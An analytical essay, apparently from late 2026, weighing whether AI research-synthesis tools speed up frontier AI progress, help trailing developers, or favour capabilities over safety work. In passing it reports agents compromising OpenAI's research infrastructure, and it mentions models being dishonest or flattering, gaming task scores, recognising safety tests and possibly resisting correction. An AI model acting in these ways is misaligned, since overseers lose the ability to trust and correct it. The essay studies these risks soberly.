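In early December 2026, Anthropic disclosed how much computing power its models take to train. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gives the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress.

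Kaplan's data show how much a model can improve after pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. These gains required computing power for reinforcement learning, but not a better pretrained model.

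The account supports one step in the acceleration objection. If algorithms have driven most recent progress, speeding up the search for better ones matters more than it would if progress came mainly from building larger models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish similarly expects that progress could speed up as AI takes on more algorithm research, even if training runs hardly grow (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

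But a company may need a lot of computing power to discover how to train a model with a small run. The disclosed figures cover the training of released models, not the experiments that led to them, and researchers may run thousands of experiments before they settle on a method. McCandlish also stresses that computing power remains an important foundation for AI research and development. The disclosure therefore shows that better algorithms are valuable, but not that researchers would find many more of them if they could read faster.

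Better algorithms may not lead directly to better models either. According to Radar Digital, METR estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Its models' measured capabilities have not accelerated nearly as much, and researchers disagree about why. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, efficiency can accelerate while capabilities do not.

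### Whether the saved hours raise the pace

The best case for premise 4 considers reading together with the rest of the research process. Coding agents have already taken over much of the engineering, so reading and judgement make up a larger share of the remaining work. A company that gets more from its researchers has a reason to buy more computing power for them, and if literature tools help people choose experiments, they make that computing power more valuable. In a model with high substitution or an r above 1, small early gains could bring forward a much larger change.

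The argument against a large speedup is that the gain shrinks at each step from faster reading to overall AI progress. Suppose reading takes a tenth of researchers' time and agents double its speed. Labour then becomes 5 to 10 percent more productive, software progress 3 to 5 percent faster, and overall AI progress 2 to 4 percent faster. If research effort is doubling every year, this puts progress ahead by about two to four weeks in total. Outside developers who build a better index or interface provide a one-time gain of this kind, while gains that grow with each generation of models come mostly from the companies that train them.

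Premise 4 is therefore right about the direction of the effect, but the effect is probably too small to make literature synthesis a bottleneck in the strict sense. A speed-up of 2 to 4 percent is much smaller than the uncertainty in every estimate of how fast AI is progressing, so nobody would notice it in the data. This judgement could be wrong mainly because a tool might also help researchers choose better experiments. In the earlier laboratory example, a tool that prevented duplicates and also raised the success rate from one in nine to one in six would make software progress about 67 percent faster, and could put the company almost nine months ahead. No current literature agent has shown an effect of that size.

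## Whether synthesis tools help trailing developers catch up

Premise 5 is that trailing developers also gain from synthesis tools. This could be true even if the tools don't help them catch up. If a tool puts every company three weeks ahead of where it would otherwise have been, a company that was three months behind is still three months behind. The gap narrows only if trailing developers gain more than the leaders do.

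Trailing developers might gain more from synthesis tools than leading developers do, because they have more to learn from other people's work. But leading developers now publish less of their research, and they have the same tools.

### The gap in December 2026

Most measurements of the gap between leading and trailing developers compare closed models with open-weight ones, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. Open-weight models only roughly represent trailing developers, because some trailing developers keep their models closed.

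Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how far an open-weight model trails by finding the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

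A gap measured this way grows by a day every day until the next release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind Fable 5.1 when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, so the company itself took 52 days to match Fable 5.1.

At that launch, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on a second Artificial Analysis index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Six weeks later, the Kimi model trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had released stronger models in the meantime, and changes to the tests between versions of the index may also have widened the gap.

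Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a similar estimate from Mozilla, of about four months for Chinese open-weight models. But in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against measuring the gap over several years with one set of benchmarks, because "every benchmark is a product of a particular era". They argue that hardly anyone used DeepSeek-R1, the celebrated Chinese model of January 2025, for economically valuable work, whereas the 2026 models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. The practical gap may have narrowed more than the scores suggest.

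The comparison also leaves out unreleased models. If Anthropic had Fable 5.1 working internally two months before its release, Moonshot was really about five months behind in early December.

### What a trailing developer may lack

A company can trail because it doesn't know about published ideas or unpublished methods, or because it lacks practical know-how, data or computing power. A synthesis tool helps much more with some of these problems than with others.

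Synthesis tools help trailing developers most with published ideas. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants made most of their early progress by adopting techniques that were already standard elsewhere. A start-up or university group training its first language model is in much the same position, and an AI agent could save it weeks of reading. Moonshot and DeepSeek have less to gain, because their researchers publish in the field themselves and presumably know its main results well.

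An agent can't look up an unpublished method, but it may be able to infer one from indirect evidence. Whether it can do so is the most disputed part of premise 5.

Practical know-how includes recognising why a training run has become unstable, or which of a paper's settings matter. Much of it never appears in papers, yet language models have acquired some of this kind of knowledge in biology. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 describes a test in which scientists wrote down laboratory procedures they had used, changed them so that they matched nothing online, and introduced errors. GPT-5.6 Sol diagnosed 48 percent of the resulting failures, compared with 36 percent for the 80th-percentile expert.

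The results for AI research are weaker. In the same report, models solved only some of 41 bugs from OpenAI's own experiments that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. In another test, agents had five hours and one graphics processor to improve a small open model. They often settled on the same few strategies and couldn't reliably design a complete training recipe for different models and goals. A trailing developer may get useful know-how from an AI model, but most of it would come from an agent that can inspect code and run experiments.

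An agent can find public datasets and explain how other groups filtered theirs, but it can't supply the records a popular chatbot collects from its users or text that a rival has licensed. It can't supply computing power either, although it may save some by steering researchers away from experiments that have already failed elsewhere.

Even a company with plenty of all five can fall behind. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models, and Google has enormous computing power. Yet Fortune (2026) reported in August that Google's models were not competitive with the best American ones on intelligence and coding benchmarks, and that some open Chinese models were also ahead. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed two release dates. Fortune blamed stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout. A literature review would not fix any of these problems. By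 late October, Gemini 4 Argon had matched GPT-6 Astra on the index that Willison cites, so a company with enough resources can also recover quickly.

### How the leading companies publish less

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) describes new rules that included a six-month embargo on some papers and a requirement for several approvals. The embargo applied to "strategic" papers about generative AI. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one researcher as saying, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general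 use now".

A six-month publication embargo is about twice as long as the current gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and the closed models. A rival three months behind would have to work out the embargoed method itself or lose more ground while waiting for the paper. By the time the paper came out, reading it would have lost most of its competitive value.

Companies have also disclosed less about finished models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that explains how developers built and tested a model, and published a six-page one three weeks later, according to Fortune (2025). Model cards are mainly about testing and safety, so the delay probably did little to slow rivals. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, covers more topics, including training data and computing power. Its average score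 fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, although the researchers changed some of the criteria between editions.

Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment in autumn 2026 are the clearest case of a company withholding information because rivals might use it. METR quotes Anthropic as saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether a conclusion depended on it, but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. Anthropic could also redact METR's review of its August risk report.

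Anthropic evidently believes that a short description could help a competitor. It may be overcautious, since a company loses little by redacting too much, and outsiders can't check. But if it is right, small pieces of information matter a great deal, and a tool that collects them well could be valuable.

### Assembling a secret from public hints

The optimistic argument for trailing developers is that leading companies can't hide everything. They sell access to their models, so anyone can measure the models' speed, price and behaviour. Their employees give talks and contribute to shared software, and often published related work before joining.

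Suppose a leading company releases a model that handles very long texts cheaply, without explaining how. Its price per word doesn't rise with the length of the text, which suggests that the model compares only some of the words with each other. One of the company's engineers published a paper on such a method two years ago, and a public software library has just added support for an unusual variant of it. An agent could connect these facts in an afternoon, but a person might never come across all three.

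A disclosure can help trailing developers even if it doesn't describe a method. When Anthropic revealed in December that most of its 2026 models had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, every rival learned that such models could be trained with that much computing power. A company that knows a result is achievable can justify spending months working out how to achieve it.

The opposite argument is that a synthesis tool is only as useful as the material it can search. As leaders publish less, the public literature increasingly consists of methods that they already know, have rejected or don't consider worth protecting. Anthropic and OpenAI can also combine everything DeepSeek and Moonshot publish with their own private results, including failures, which DeepSeek and Moonshot can't see.

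Inferring a method also produces possibilities that someone still has to test. Suppose a trailing developer has eight plausible explanations for a rival's result, one of which is correct, and each takes ten days to test. Testing them in random order would take 45 days on average. An agent that correctly narrowed the list to four would reduce this to 25 days. But if the agent discarded the right explanation, the developer would test four wrong ones before returning to the discarded ones, and would take 65 days on average.

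If an agent kept the right explanation 64 percent of the time, the average would fall from 45 days to about 39. Wen and colleagues' trained predictor had that accuracy on pairs of language-processing ideas. The comparison is loose because choosing between two ideas is a different task, but it suggests that hints help much less if the tool interpreting them is often wrong.

### How other companies rebuilt o1

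The best-known case of rebuilding a withheld method began in September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasoned at length before answering and was much better at mathematics and programming than earlier ones. OpenAI disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning and that results improved with more training and more time to reason. It didn't publish the details of its method, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users.

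The public literature contained several possible explanations of how o1 worked. OpenAI had published work in 2023 on training a second model to grade each step of a solution. Programs that play Go had become superhuman by searching through a tree of possible moves, and a language model might search through possible lines of reasoning in the same way. Many outside researchers tried to rebuild o1 using these ideas.

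DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with open weights and a paper on its training. DeepSeek mainly trained the model on problems with checkable answers, using a reinforcement learning algorithm called GRPO. In a version trained by reinforcement learning alone, accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. DeepSeek had also tried two more complex methods, grading individual steps and searching a tree of solutions, and reported that neither had worked well for it.

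DeepSeek's R1 gives some support to the optimistic argument. DeepSeek quickly matched the secret method behind o1, releasing R1 130 days after o1's preview by Raschka's count. The techniques it needed were also public, including GRPO, which DeepSeek itself had published in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared.

But a synthesis tool might not have found the answer any sooner. An agent that surveyed the literature in October 2024 would probably have recommended step-by-step grading and tree search, because they had the most published support. DeepSeek found by experiment that they were worse. It also had a strong base model, without which the simple recipe would have achieved much less.

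DeepSeek did nearly all of this work before commercial deep-research agents were widely available. The lag has not shrunk steadily since then, as it might have if such agents had made catching up much easier. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, and in 2026 it was 95 days for Kimi K3, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Ergo. The companies differ in resources, and the leaders may have sped up too, so the figures can't rule out an effect, but they show no sign of a large one.

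R1 also shows how fast a method spreads once someone publishes it. Within days, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, reproduced the basic effect in a small model on a number game for about $30. A synthesis tool can add little when a paper is clear and gives a working recipe.

### Rebuilding research from the paper alone

*PaperBench* (2025) measures how well an agent can replicate published research when it has the full paper. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues gave agents 20 papers from ICML 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. Each agent had to write all the code without looking at the original code, and supply a script to reproduce the results. The testers then ran the script on a clean machine.

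One of each paper's authors helped break the paper down into specific requirements, 8,316 across all the papers. Each requirement concerns whether the code is correct, whether it runs, or whether the results match the paper. A language model marks each one as passed or failed, and the score is a weighted average. An agent gets credit for completing part of a paper, so a score of 50 percent doesn't mean that it rebuilt half the papers.

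The best agent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21 percent. On three of the papers, the best of three attempts by people with machine-learning doctorates scored 41 percent after 48 hours of work, compared with 27 percent for OpenAI's o1. When Starace and colleagues graded only whether the code looked correct, o1 scored 43 percent on the full set. Agents could therefore write much of the necessary code without getting it to produce the published results.

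Even these scores may overstate how well agents could copy secret methods. The papers left out so many details that Starace and colleagues had to ask the authors for clarifications, which they passed on to the agents. A company trying to copy a rival's secret method has no paper to start from and can't ask the rival for clarifications.

Agents have improved much since then. OpenAI reports that a version of GPT-5.6 without its usual safety restrictions scored 85 percent on a test of rebuilding biological AI models from published papers, up from 82 percent for GPT-5.5. Agents have also saturated CORE-Bench, an easier test that supplies the original code, as the title of *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) suggests. A company with good agents and enough computing power can probably now replicate a well-described machine-learning method without much difficulty.

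AI agents still fail on harder material. *PaperBenchX* (2026) tests whether agents can reproduce key experiments from papers in 12 research areas, using each field's specialised software. 黄 (2026), in *复现论文，10 个模型集体“翻车”！PaperBenchX 找到了 AI 科研的卡点*, reports that for 70 of the 93 experiments, none of the ten agents scored above 90 percent, the threshold for full reproduction. GPT-6 Astra did best, fully reproducing 13 experiments. Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3, all from Chinese companies, reproduced seven each, as did Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

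The agents scored above 60 percent on average for setting up experiments and for running them, but only about 43 percent for whether the results supported the paper's claim. In one task, Astra had to simulate eight small antennas inside a phone. It correctly copied a crucial dimension from the paper into a settings file, but then ran nearly three hours of work on a structure that didn't use that dimension, so the experiment was wrong.

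Some tests come closer to the problem of a withheld method. *NatureBench* (2026) describes two in which parts of a study's code are hidden and the agent must recover the reported experiments, and another in which the agent is given a broad question and must rediscover a known finding. But the answers in such tests are published, so a model may have seen them in training. A better test would use a method that a company had kept secret and later disclosed, and would limit the agent to what was public before the disclosure.

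### Research agents that anyone can run

Trailing developers don't depend on American companies for their tools. In September 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba released Tongyi DeepResearch, a deep-research agent with open weights, and described how it had trained the model. The model has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each word fragment, so it takes relatively little computing power to run. It scored 32.9 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, compared with 26.6 percent for OpenAI's Deep Research at its launch seven months earlier. On BrowseComp, which tests how well a model finds obscure facts online, it scored 43.4 percent, compared with 51.5 percent for OpenAI's Deep Research.

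Other groups continue to publish their methods for building research agents. *S1-DeepResearch* (Dong, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent meant to go beyond search to longer research tasks that combine planning, gathering evidence, reasoning and writing reports. Trailing developers have contributed a good share of these public methods.

Open weights are especially useful to a company that worries about secrecy, because it can run the agent on its own computers and let it read internal notes, code and failed experiments without sending any of this to a competitor. The company would then have a smaller version of what the leaders already have, a single tool that searches both public and private results.

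These agents also weaken the case for withholding other tools. If Elicit or Ai2 refused to serve AI developers, Moonshot could still use Tongyi DeepResearch or build an agent on its own Kimi models.

### Learning from the leaders' models directly

A trailing developer can also learn from a rival's model without knowing how the rival trained it. It can use distillation, which means collecting a strong model's answers and training its own model to imitate them. A group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University tried this in late 2024, after setting out to rebuild o1. It trained a model on tens of thousands of examples obtained from o1, and that model beat o1-preview on a mathematics competition. The group worried that such shortcuts would discourage researchers from working out the underlying method.

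In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude on a large scale. It alleged that they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation, and outsiders can't tell how much the exchanges improved the companies' models. But distillation would help explain how a company can follow a leader's new model within two or three months, even when the leader has published nothing about its training.

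Trailing developers also do original research, as DeepSeek did with GRPO, and hire people with experience elsewhere. Reaching a given level of ability also takes less computing power each year. Since all of these can narrow the gap with leading developers, the size of the gap is poor evidence of whether synthesis tools have helped.

### Who gains more

Premise 5 is true in the sense that trailing developers get some benefit. They can use capable research agents, some of which are free to download, and a group new to a subject probably saves more time than an experienced one. But the groups with the most to learn from the literature, such as small start-ups and university laboratories, usually also have the least computing power, so faster reading alone won't bring them close to the frontier.

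Companies that are already close to the leaders have less to gain. If better reading is worth two to four weeks of progress in total, and a company like Moonshot gained four weeks while the leaders gained two, a gap of 93 days would shrink to 79. If the leaders gained more, because their agents are stronger and can search more private results, the gap would widen by a similar amount. The evidence doesn't show which is more likely, but either change would be smaller than the difference between Kimi K3's lag and Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag.

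Synthesis tools would help trailing developers more if agents became good at working out secret methods from indirect evidence and could test their guesses with little computing power. But much of that ability would come from running experiments, and the company with more computing power can run more of them.

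## Why capabilities research might gain more than safety research, or less

Even a speed-up of a few weeks could do harm if safety research gets too little of it. Premise 6, that capabilities research gains more than safety research, could mean that it gains more in total because more people do it, or that each capabilities researcher gains more than each safety researcher. A related argument is that even equal gains do harm, because dangerous AI arrives sooner and leaves less calendar time to prepare.

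### Total gain, gain per researcher and lost time

Suppose a hypothetical field has 920 capabilities researchers and 80 safety researchers, and a new literature tool makes the capabilities researchers 5 percent more productive and the safety researchers 10 percent more productive. Capabilities research gains the equivalent of 46 extra researchers, and safety research gains the equivalent of eight. The total gain is nearly six times as large for capabilities research, even though each safety researcher gains twice as much.

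Suppose capabilities researchers would produce a dangerous system in five years without the tool, and the date depends only on their productivity. With the tool, the system arrives almost three months sooner. By then, the safety researchers have completed 419 researcher-years of work instead of 400, so they are better prepared. But a legislature that needs five years to pass and enforce a law has almost three months less, and so does anyone who wants to watch how a released model behaves over several years.

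If both groups had gained 5 percent, the safety researchers would have completed 400 researcher-years, the same as without the tool. Equal gains therefore harm only work that the tool can't speed up. The forum post *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* gives examples, including campaigning for a pause in AI development and building technology to verify how companies use their computing power. In the comments, its author doubts that having AI from six months in the future would make it much easier for safety advocates in Congress to pass bills, but thinks it would help AI companies a lot.

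The total gain across all researchers matters least. If every capabilities researcher becomes 5 percent more productive, the dangerous system arrives three months sooner whether there are 920 of them or 92. The number of people matters more when a company decides who can use its tool, because a typical new user is much more likely to work on capabilities than on safety.

### Safety's share of AI research

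*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted by three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019. Safety papers rose from nine (0.3 percent) in 2019 to 999 (8.3 percent) in 2026, although one of the three 2026 conferences had not yet taken place. The classifier used only titles and abstracts, and the boundary between safety and neighbouring subjects such as reliability is blurred.

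*Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory, gives a lower figure for safety, about 2 percent of AI research articles from 2018 to 2023, even with a very broad definition. Its data cover far more than the leading conferences and end just before safety's share of conference papers rose most quickly.

The imbalance looks larger when measured by headcount. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) estimated that there were about 300 capabilities researchers for every one working on the safety of artificial general intelligence. About seven of OpenAI's roughly 400 staff worked on its scalable alignment team. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, made a rough count in March and concluded that the people focused on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight".

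With safety papers at 8.3 percent of the total, there are 11 other papers for each one, though some of those concern fairness or reliability rather than capabilities. If a tool made other researchers 5 percent more productive, it would have to make safety researchers 55 percent more productive for the two groups' total gains to be equal. No reading tool is likely to do that. So if premise 6 refers to total gain, it is true of almost anything that all researchers use, such as faster laptops.

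### Scores, money and quick experiments

Each capabilities researcher might gain more than each safety researcher because capabilities results are often easier to judge. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, distinguishes three kinds of work. In "number-go-up" research, people check whether a measurable score improved. In normal science, they check whether an experiment is informative or a proof is correct. In conceptual research, which includes philosophy and much thinking about the future, they mostly have to judge an answer by thinking about it. Capabilities research has many clear scores, while some alignment research is conceptual.

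AI developers can train agents much more easily on work with clear scores. Forethought says this is partly why coding agents are so good. It considers conceptual research the hardest case, because rewarding answers that people find helpful may produce persuasive answers instead of true ones. A safety researcher who asks an agent to compare theories of how AI might deceive people could therefore get a worse report than an engineer who asks about training speed.

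But clear scores mostly help agents that run experiments. A literature report has no simple score in either capabilities or safety research, and a team that can test 20 methods overnight has less reason to look them up. Much safety research also has measurable results. Carlsmith classes a lot of alignment research as normal science and is fairly optimistic about people's ability to evaluate it.

Quick experiments may give capabilities researchers a more important advantage by letting them turn an AI tool's findings into results much sooner. If an agent finds ten published ways to stop a model from overlooking the middle of a long text, a capabilities team can test all ten within days and keep the best. A safety team that asks whether a much more capable future model would resist correction can't test the answers on that model, because it doesn't exist yet.

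Capabilities researchers may depend less on reading than alignment researchers do. The 2023 post *Cyborgism* describes capabilities research as largely trial and error, with mathematics often used to sketch an intuition, and alignment research as wordier and more philosophical. If engineers make progress by trying things until something works, a better summary of the theory won't help them much. But *Cyborgism* also warns that people who have made progress with so little understanding might benefit a great deal from thinking better.

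Capabilities teams also have more money. Few universities or non-profit safety groups could afford to give every researcher as much AI as the median OpenAI researcher uses. But most of that money pays for code and experiments, and literature reports are cheap by comparison. Anyone can download an open agent such as Tongyi DeepResearch, and safety researchers at OpenAI can presumably use the same agents as their colleagues.

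It is less clear that capabilities researchers adopt reading tools sooner than safety researchers. A large company can give a tool to thousands of staff at once, but people from communities worried about AI risk were among the first to use Elicit. Any head start disappears once everyone uses the tools.

### Where reading matters more to safety research

Safety questions often involve several disciplines. Suppose a government wants to know whether AI companies should have to show that a model is safe before releasing it. A good answer would draw on the history of aircraft and drug approval, the statistics of rare failures, liability law and evidence on how well tests predict a model's behaviour. Few people know all of this literature, so an agent that collects it in an afternoon could save weeks of work.

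Current agents are weak at combining documents and at recognising useful papers from outside a project's subject. Capabilities researchers also borrow from other fields, such as statistics and neuroscience. Safety researchers may need the tools more and still have a smaller share of that need met.

Some safety work takes very little computing power. A researcher who compares laws or examines an argument can use a saved hour without waiting for a training run. Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour implies that a 10 percent increase in labour speeds up AI software progress by about 5 percent. If the exponent for a branch of safety research were 0.9, the same increase would speed it up by 9 percent.

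This advantage applies to less of the field than it once did. *A genealogy of AI safety* lists notable events in the field's history, and the share involving foundations and strategy fell from 67 percent in 2005–2013 to 6 percent in 2024–2026. Among the conference papers, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a neural network), alignment training, adversarial robustness and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) account for 73 percent of safety work. Agent foundations, policy and strategy together account for less than 3 percent, although researchers in those areas often publish elsewhere. Most of the larger areas involve experiments on models, and some of those experiments need a lot of computing power.

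Safety research also relies more on public literature than capabilities research does. Frontier developers withhold many of their best training methods, so capabilities researchers near the frontier can't find them with a search tool. Safety researchers have less reason to keep their results from competitors. ETO found that the average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. This may mean that researchers build on safety results unusually often, or just that safety became a popular topic.

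But a tool that indexes only journals and conferences would miss much of the public work on safety, which appears in blog posts, reports and preprints. And even a complete summary can't settle some of the main disputes. Carlsmith cites a complaint by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that people spent ten years unable to tell whether Yudkowsky or the alignment researcher Paul Christiano was right. An agent could describe both positions accurately in minutes, but that wouldn't help the reader decide who was right.

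Safety research has few experienced people, and newcomers wrote much of the recent work. In 2019, five of the nine safety conference papers had a link to one of the safety organisations or funders tracked in the conference study, but in 2026 only 150 of the 954 papers whose text could be retrieved did. Someone who moves into safety from another area may have no colleague to ask which ideas have already failed, and an agent could partly make up for that.

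The same shortage makes the agent's answers harder to check. Carlsmith points out that alignment is a young field with few examples of good work and few experts who can give feedback, which also makes it harder to train AI to do alignment research. A newcomer who can't recognise a poor answer may lose more time to a misleading report than an experienced engineer would.

The arguments for a larger capabilities gain are mostly about what researchers do after reading, while several of the arguments for a larger safety gain are about reading itself. A tool that only reads therefore probably helps safety researchers about as much as capabilities researchers, and perhaps somewhat more. This is less likely for an agent such as Codex, which can read a paper and test its method in the same session.

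### What Ought and *Cyborgism* proposed

Ought answered the acceleration objection partly by arguing that if Elicit were good enough to have a large effect on capabilities research, it would also be very useful for safety research and for thinking about existential risk.

This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that only capabilities researchers would benefit, but it doesn't show that the benefits are larger than the harm. If a tool does two units of harm and one unit of good, a version that is twice as useful does four units of harm and two of good, so the net harm doubles. Ought needed another reason to expect more good than harm, and it gave two. Elicit would encourage developers to build AI from steps that people can inspect, and Ought would concentrate on supporting safety researchers, especially those doing conceptual work. Ought admitted that it wasn't yet doing the second of these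 very well. Elicit now has millions of users, so it can no longer rely on its choice of audience to keep the ratio favourable.

*Cyborgism* proposes a more cautious plan. Alignment researchers would learn to work closely with language models, using software that lets them explore many possible continuations of a text and choose among them. The researchers would do all the steering, so nobody would need to build a more autonomous AI. Even so, *Cyborgism* says the "weakest link" in its plan is the chance that capabilities researchers would use the same tools.

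It suggests avoiding public demonstrations and tools that work without setup, and restricting access if that isn't enough. But it predicts that these barriers will become less effective as the tools become more useful, and recommends that developers be ready to abandon a project. *Results from a survey on tool use and workflows in alignment* likewise calls use by capabilities researchers a "central danger" of productivity tools, and its organisers planned to build tools specifically for alignment.

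Restricting access looks less promising in 2026. Capable research agents are already public, so withholding one more would deprive capabilities researchers of little. And if access went only to people with links to known safety organisations, it would exclude the researchers behind about five in six safety papers, judging by the conference figures. A tool can still favour safety through its content. For example, a good index of safety forums, incident reports and AI legislation would do little to help someone train a larger model.

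### Automating alignment research

In 2022, Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, proposed a more ambitious approach. People would first build an AI that could safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, then use it to help solve the harder problem of aligning more capable systems. Leike called this first AI a minimum viable product for alignment. Reading and synthesising research would be only part of its job.

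*Cyborgism* argued that the language models of the time were poor research assistants because they had trouble pursuing goals, staying on a subject for long and keeping in touch with reality. It warned that correcting those faults would be capabilities research, and that dangerous agents might be close by the time the assistants became useful. Developers have since corrected many of these faults for commercial reasons, so the objection is weaker against safety researchers who use existing agents than it was against a plan to create them.

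Yudkowsky's complaint about the ten-year dispute was also an objection to plans like Leike's. If people can't tell which of two honest humans is right about alignment, they will find it even harder to judge a proposal from an AI that may be lying. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* similarly argues that a lack of trust will hold back the automation of alignment research more than a lack of skill, because current models can be dishonest or tell users what they want to hear. A long reply to the post accepts part of this but notes that Claude Opus 5.5 helps much more with empirical alignment research than Opus 4.1 did. As long as models stay about as well aligned as they are now, further gains in skill should keep helping.

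Carlsmith defends a version of Leike's plan. He describes one feedback loop in which better AI speeds up capabilities research and another in which it speeds up safety research. If the capabilities loop accelerates while safety research still depends on slow, scarce human labour, he expects disaster unless companies hold back. He would start by automating alignment research that people can check through experiments or formal proofs, then use that research to develop better ways of evaluating conceptual work.

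In response to the acceleration objection, Carlsmith argues that safety projects can focus on using AI labour well once it exists, without making it available sooner. He also thinks companies already spend so much on capabilities that safety-motivated projects add little, and that the projects' benefits can easily outweigh this addition. For literature tools, this favours teaching safety researchers to use existing agents, which has almost no effect on capabilities, over building a better general-purpose agent.

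OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that "An automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". The system probably can do both, but the balance between the two kinds of research depends on how the company assigns it. Suppose a company has agents that do the work of 1,000 researchers and uses 8 percent of them for safety. If it doubles the number of agents and keeps the same percentage, both kinds of research grow by the same proportion. It could also immediately assign all the new agents to safety, which would be impossible with human staff because experienced safety researchers are scarce.

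On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. For the next two and a half weeks, most of the computing power for reinforcement learning on its Astra-class models went to testing safety and security improvements. Outside such emergencies, its priorities seem to be different. *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us* summarises an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, who thinks developers can steer progress and have so far steered it largely towards recursive self-improvement, along with automated alignment researchers. OpenAI warns that nobody can assume safety research will keep pace.

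### Research that serves both aims

Comparing the two gains assumes we can tell safety research from capabilities research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard counterexample. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the method to align AI with human wishes, and companies then used it to turn language models into popular products. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts 25 preprints on RLHF in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, by which time it had become standard practice in machine learning.

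If a literature tool had helped a safety team develop RLHF a year earlier, a record of the tool's users would show a gain for safety, but the effect on capabilities might have been larger. Judging such a case requires knowing who uses the result as well as who produced it.

Interpretability is a harder case, and it is the largest area of safety research at the conferences, with 657 of the 2,328 papers. If a researcher found the part of a network that makes it overlook the middle of a long text, an engineer could use the finding to build a more capable model, and an auditor could use it to check whether a model will ignore a safety rule in a long set of instructions. Counting all interpretability papers as capabilities research would lower safety's share of conference papers since 2019 from 4.2 to 3.0 percent, and counting alignment training as capabilities research as well would lower it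 to 2.2 percent.

Some evaluation work mainly helps safety, such as making models less able to recognise safety tests. Other work, such as stopping agents from earning high scores without doing the intended task, also makes the agents more useful to customers.

*Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* extends this worry to philosophy. Alignment researchers want AI that reasons well about questions whose answers can't be checked, but the same skill might help an AI invent a new training method. The post points to the instruction "let's think step by step", which began as a simple way to get better answers and helped lead to today's reasoning models.

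The long reply to the post doubts that philosophical skill spreads so far. In its example, one of the last speakers of Ainu, an endangered language of Japan, creates data to teach a model the language. The model could become much better at debating ethics in Ainu without getting any better at it in English. The reply also reports that when its author proposes training data for philosophy, capabilities researchers often say it is too far from customers' tasks to help much. Companies are already working directly on AI research skills anyway. These are reasonable grounds to expect little spillover from a narrow dataset, but they apply less to a general literature tool, which engineers can use without any spillover.

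Research that serves both capabilities and safety doesn't clearly support premise 6. The more the two kinds of research overlap, the more similar their gains are. If they overlapped completely, neither could gain more than the other, and the remaining harm would come from lost calendar time.

### What premise 6 needs

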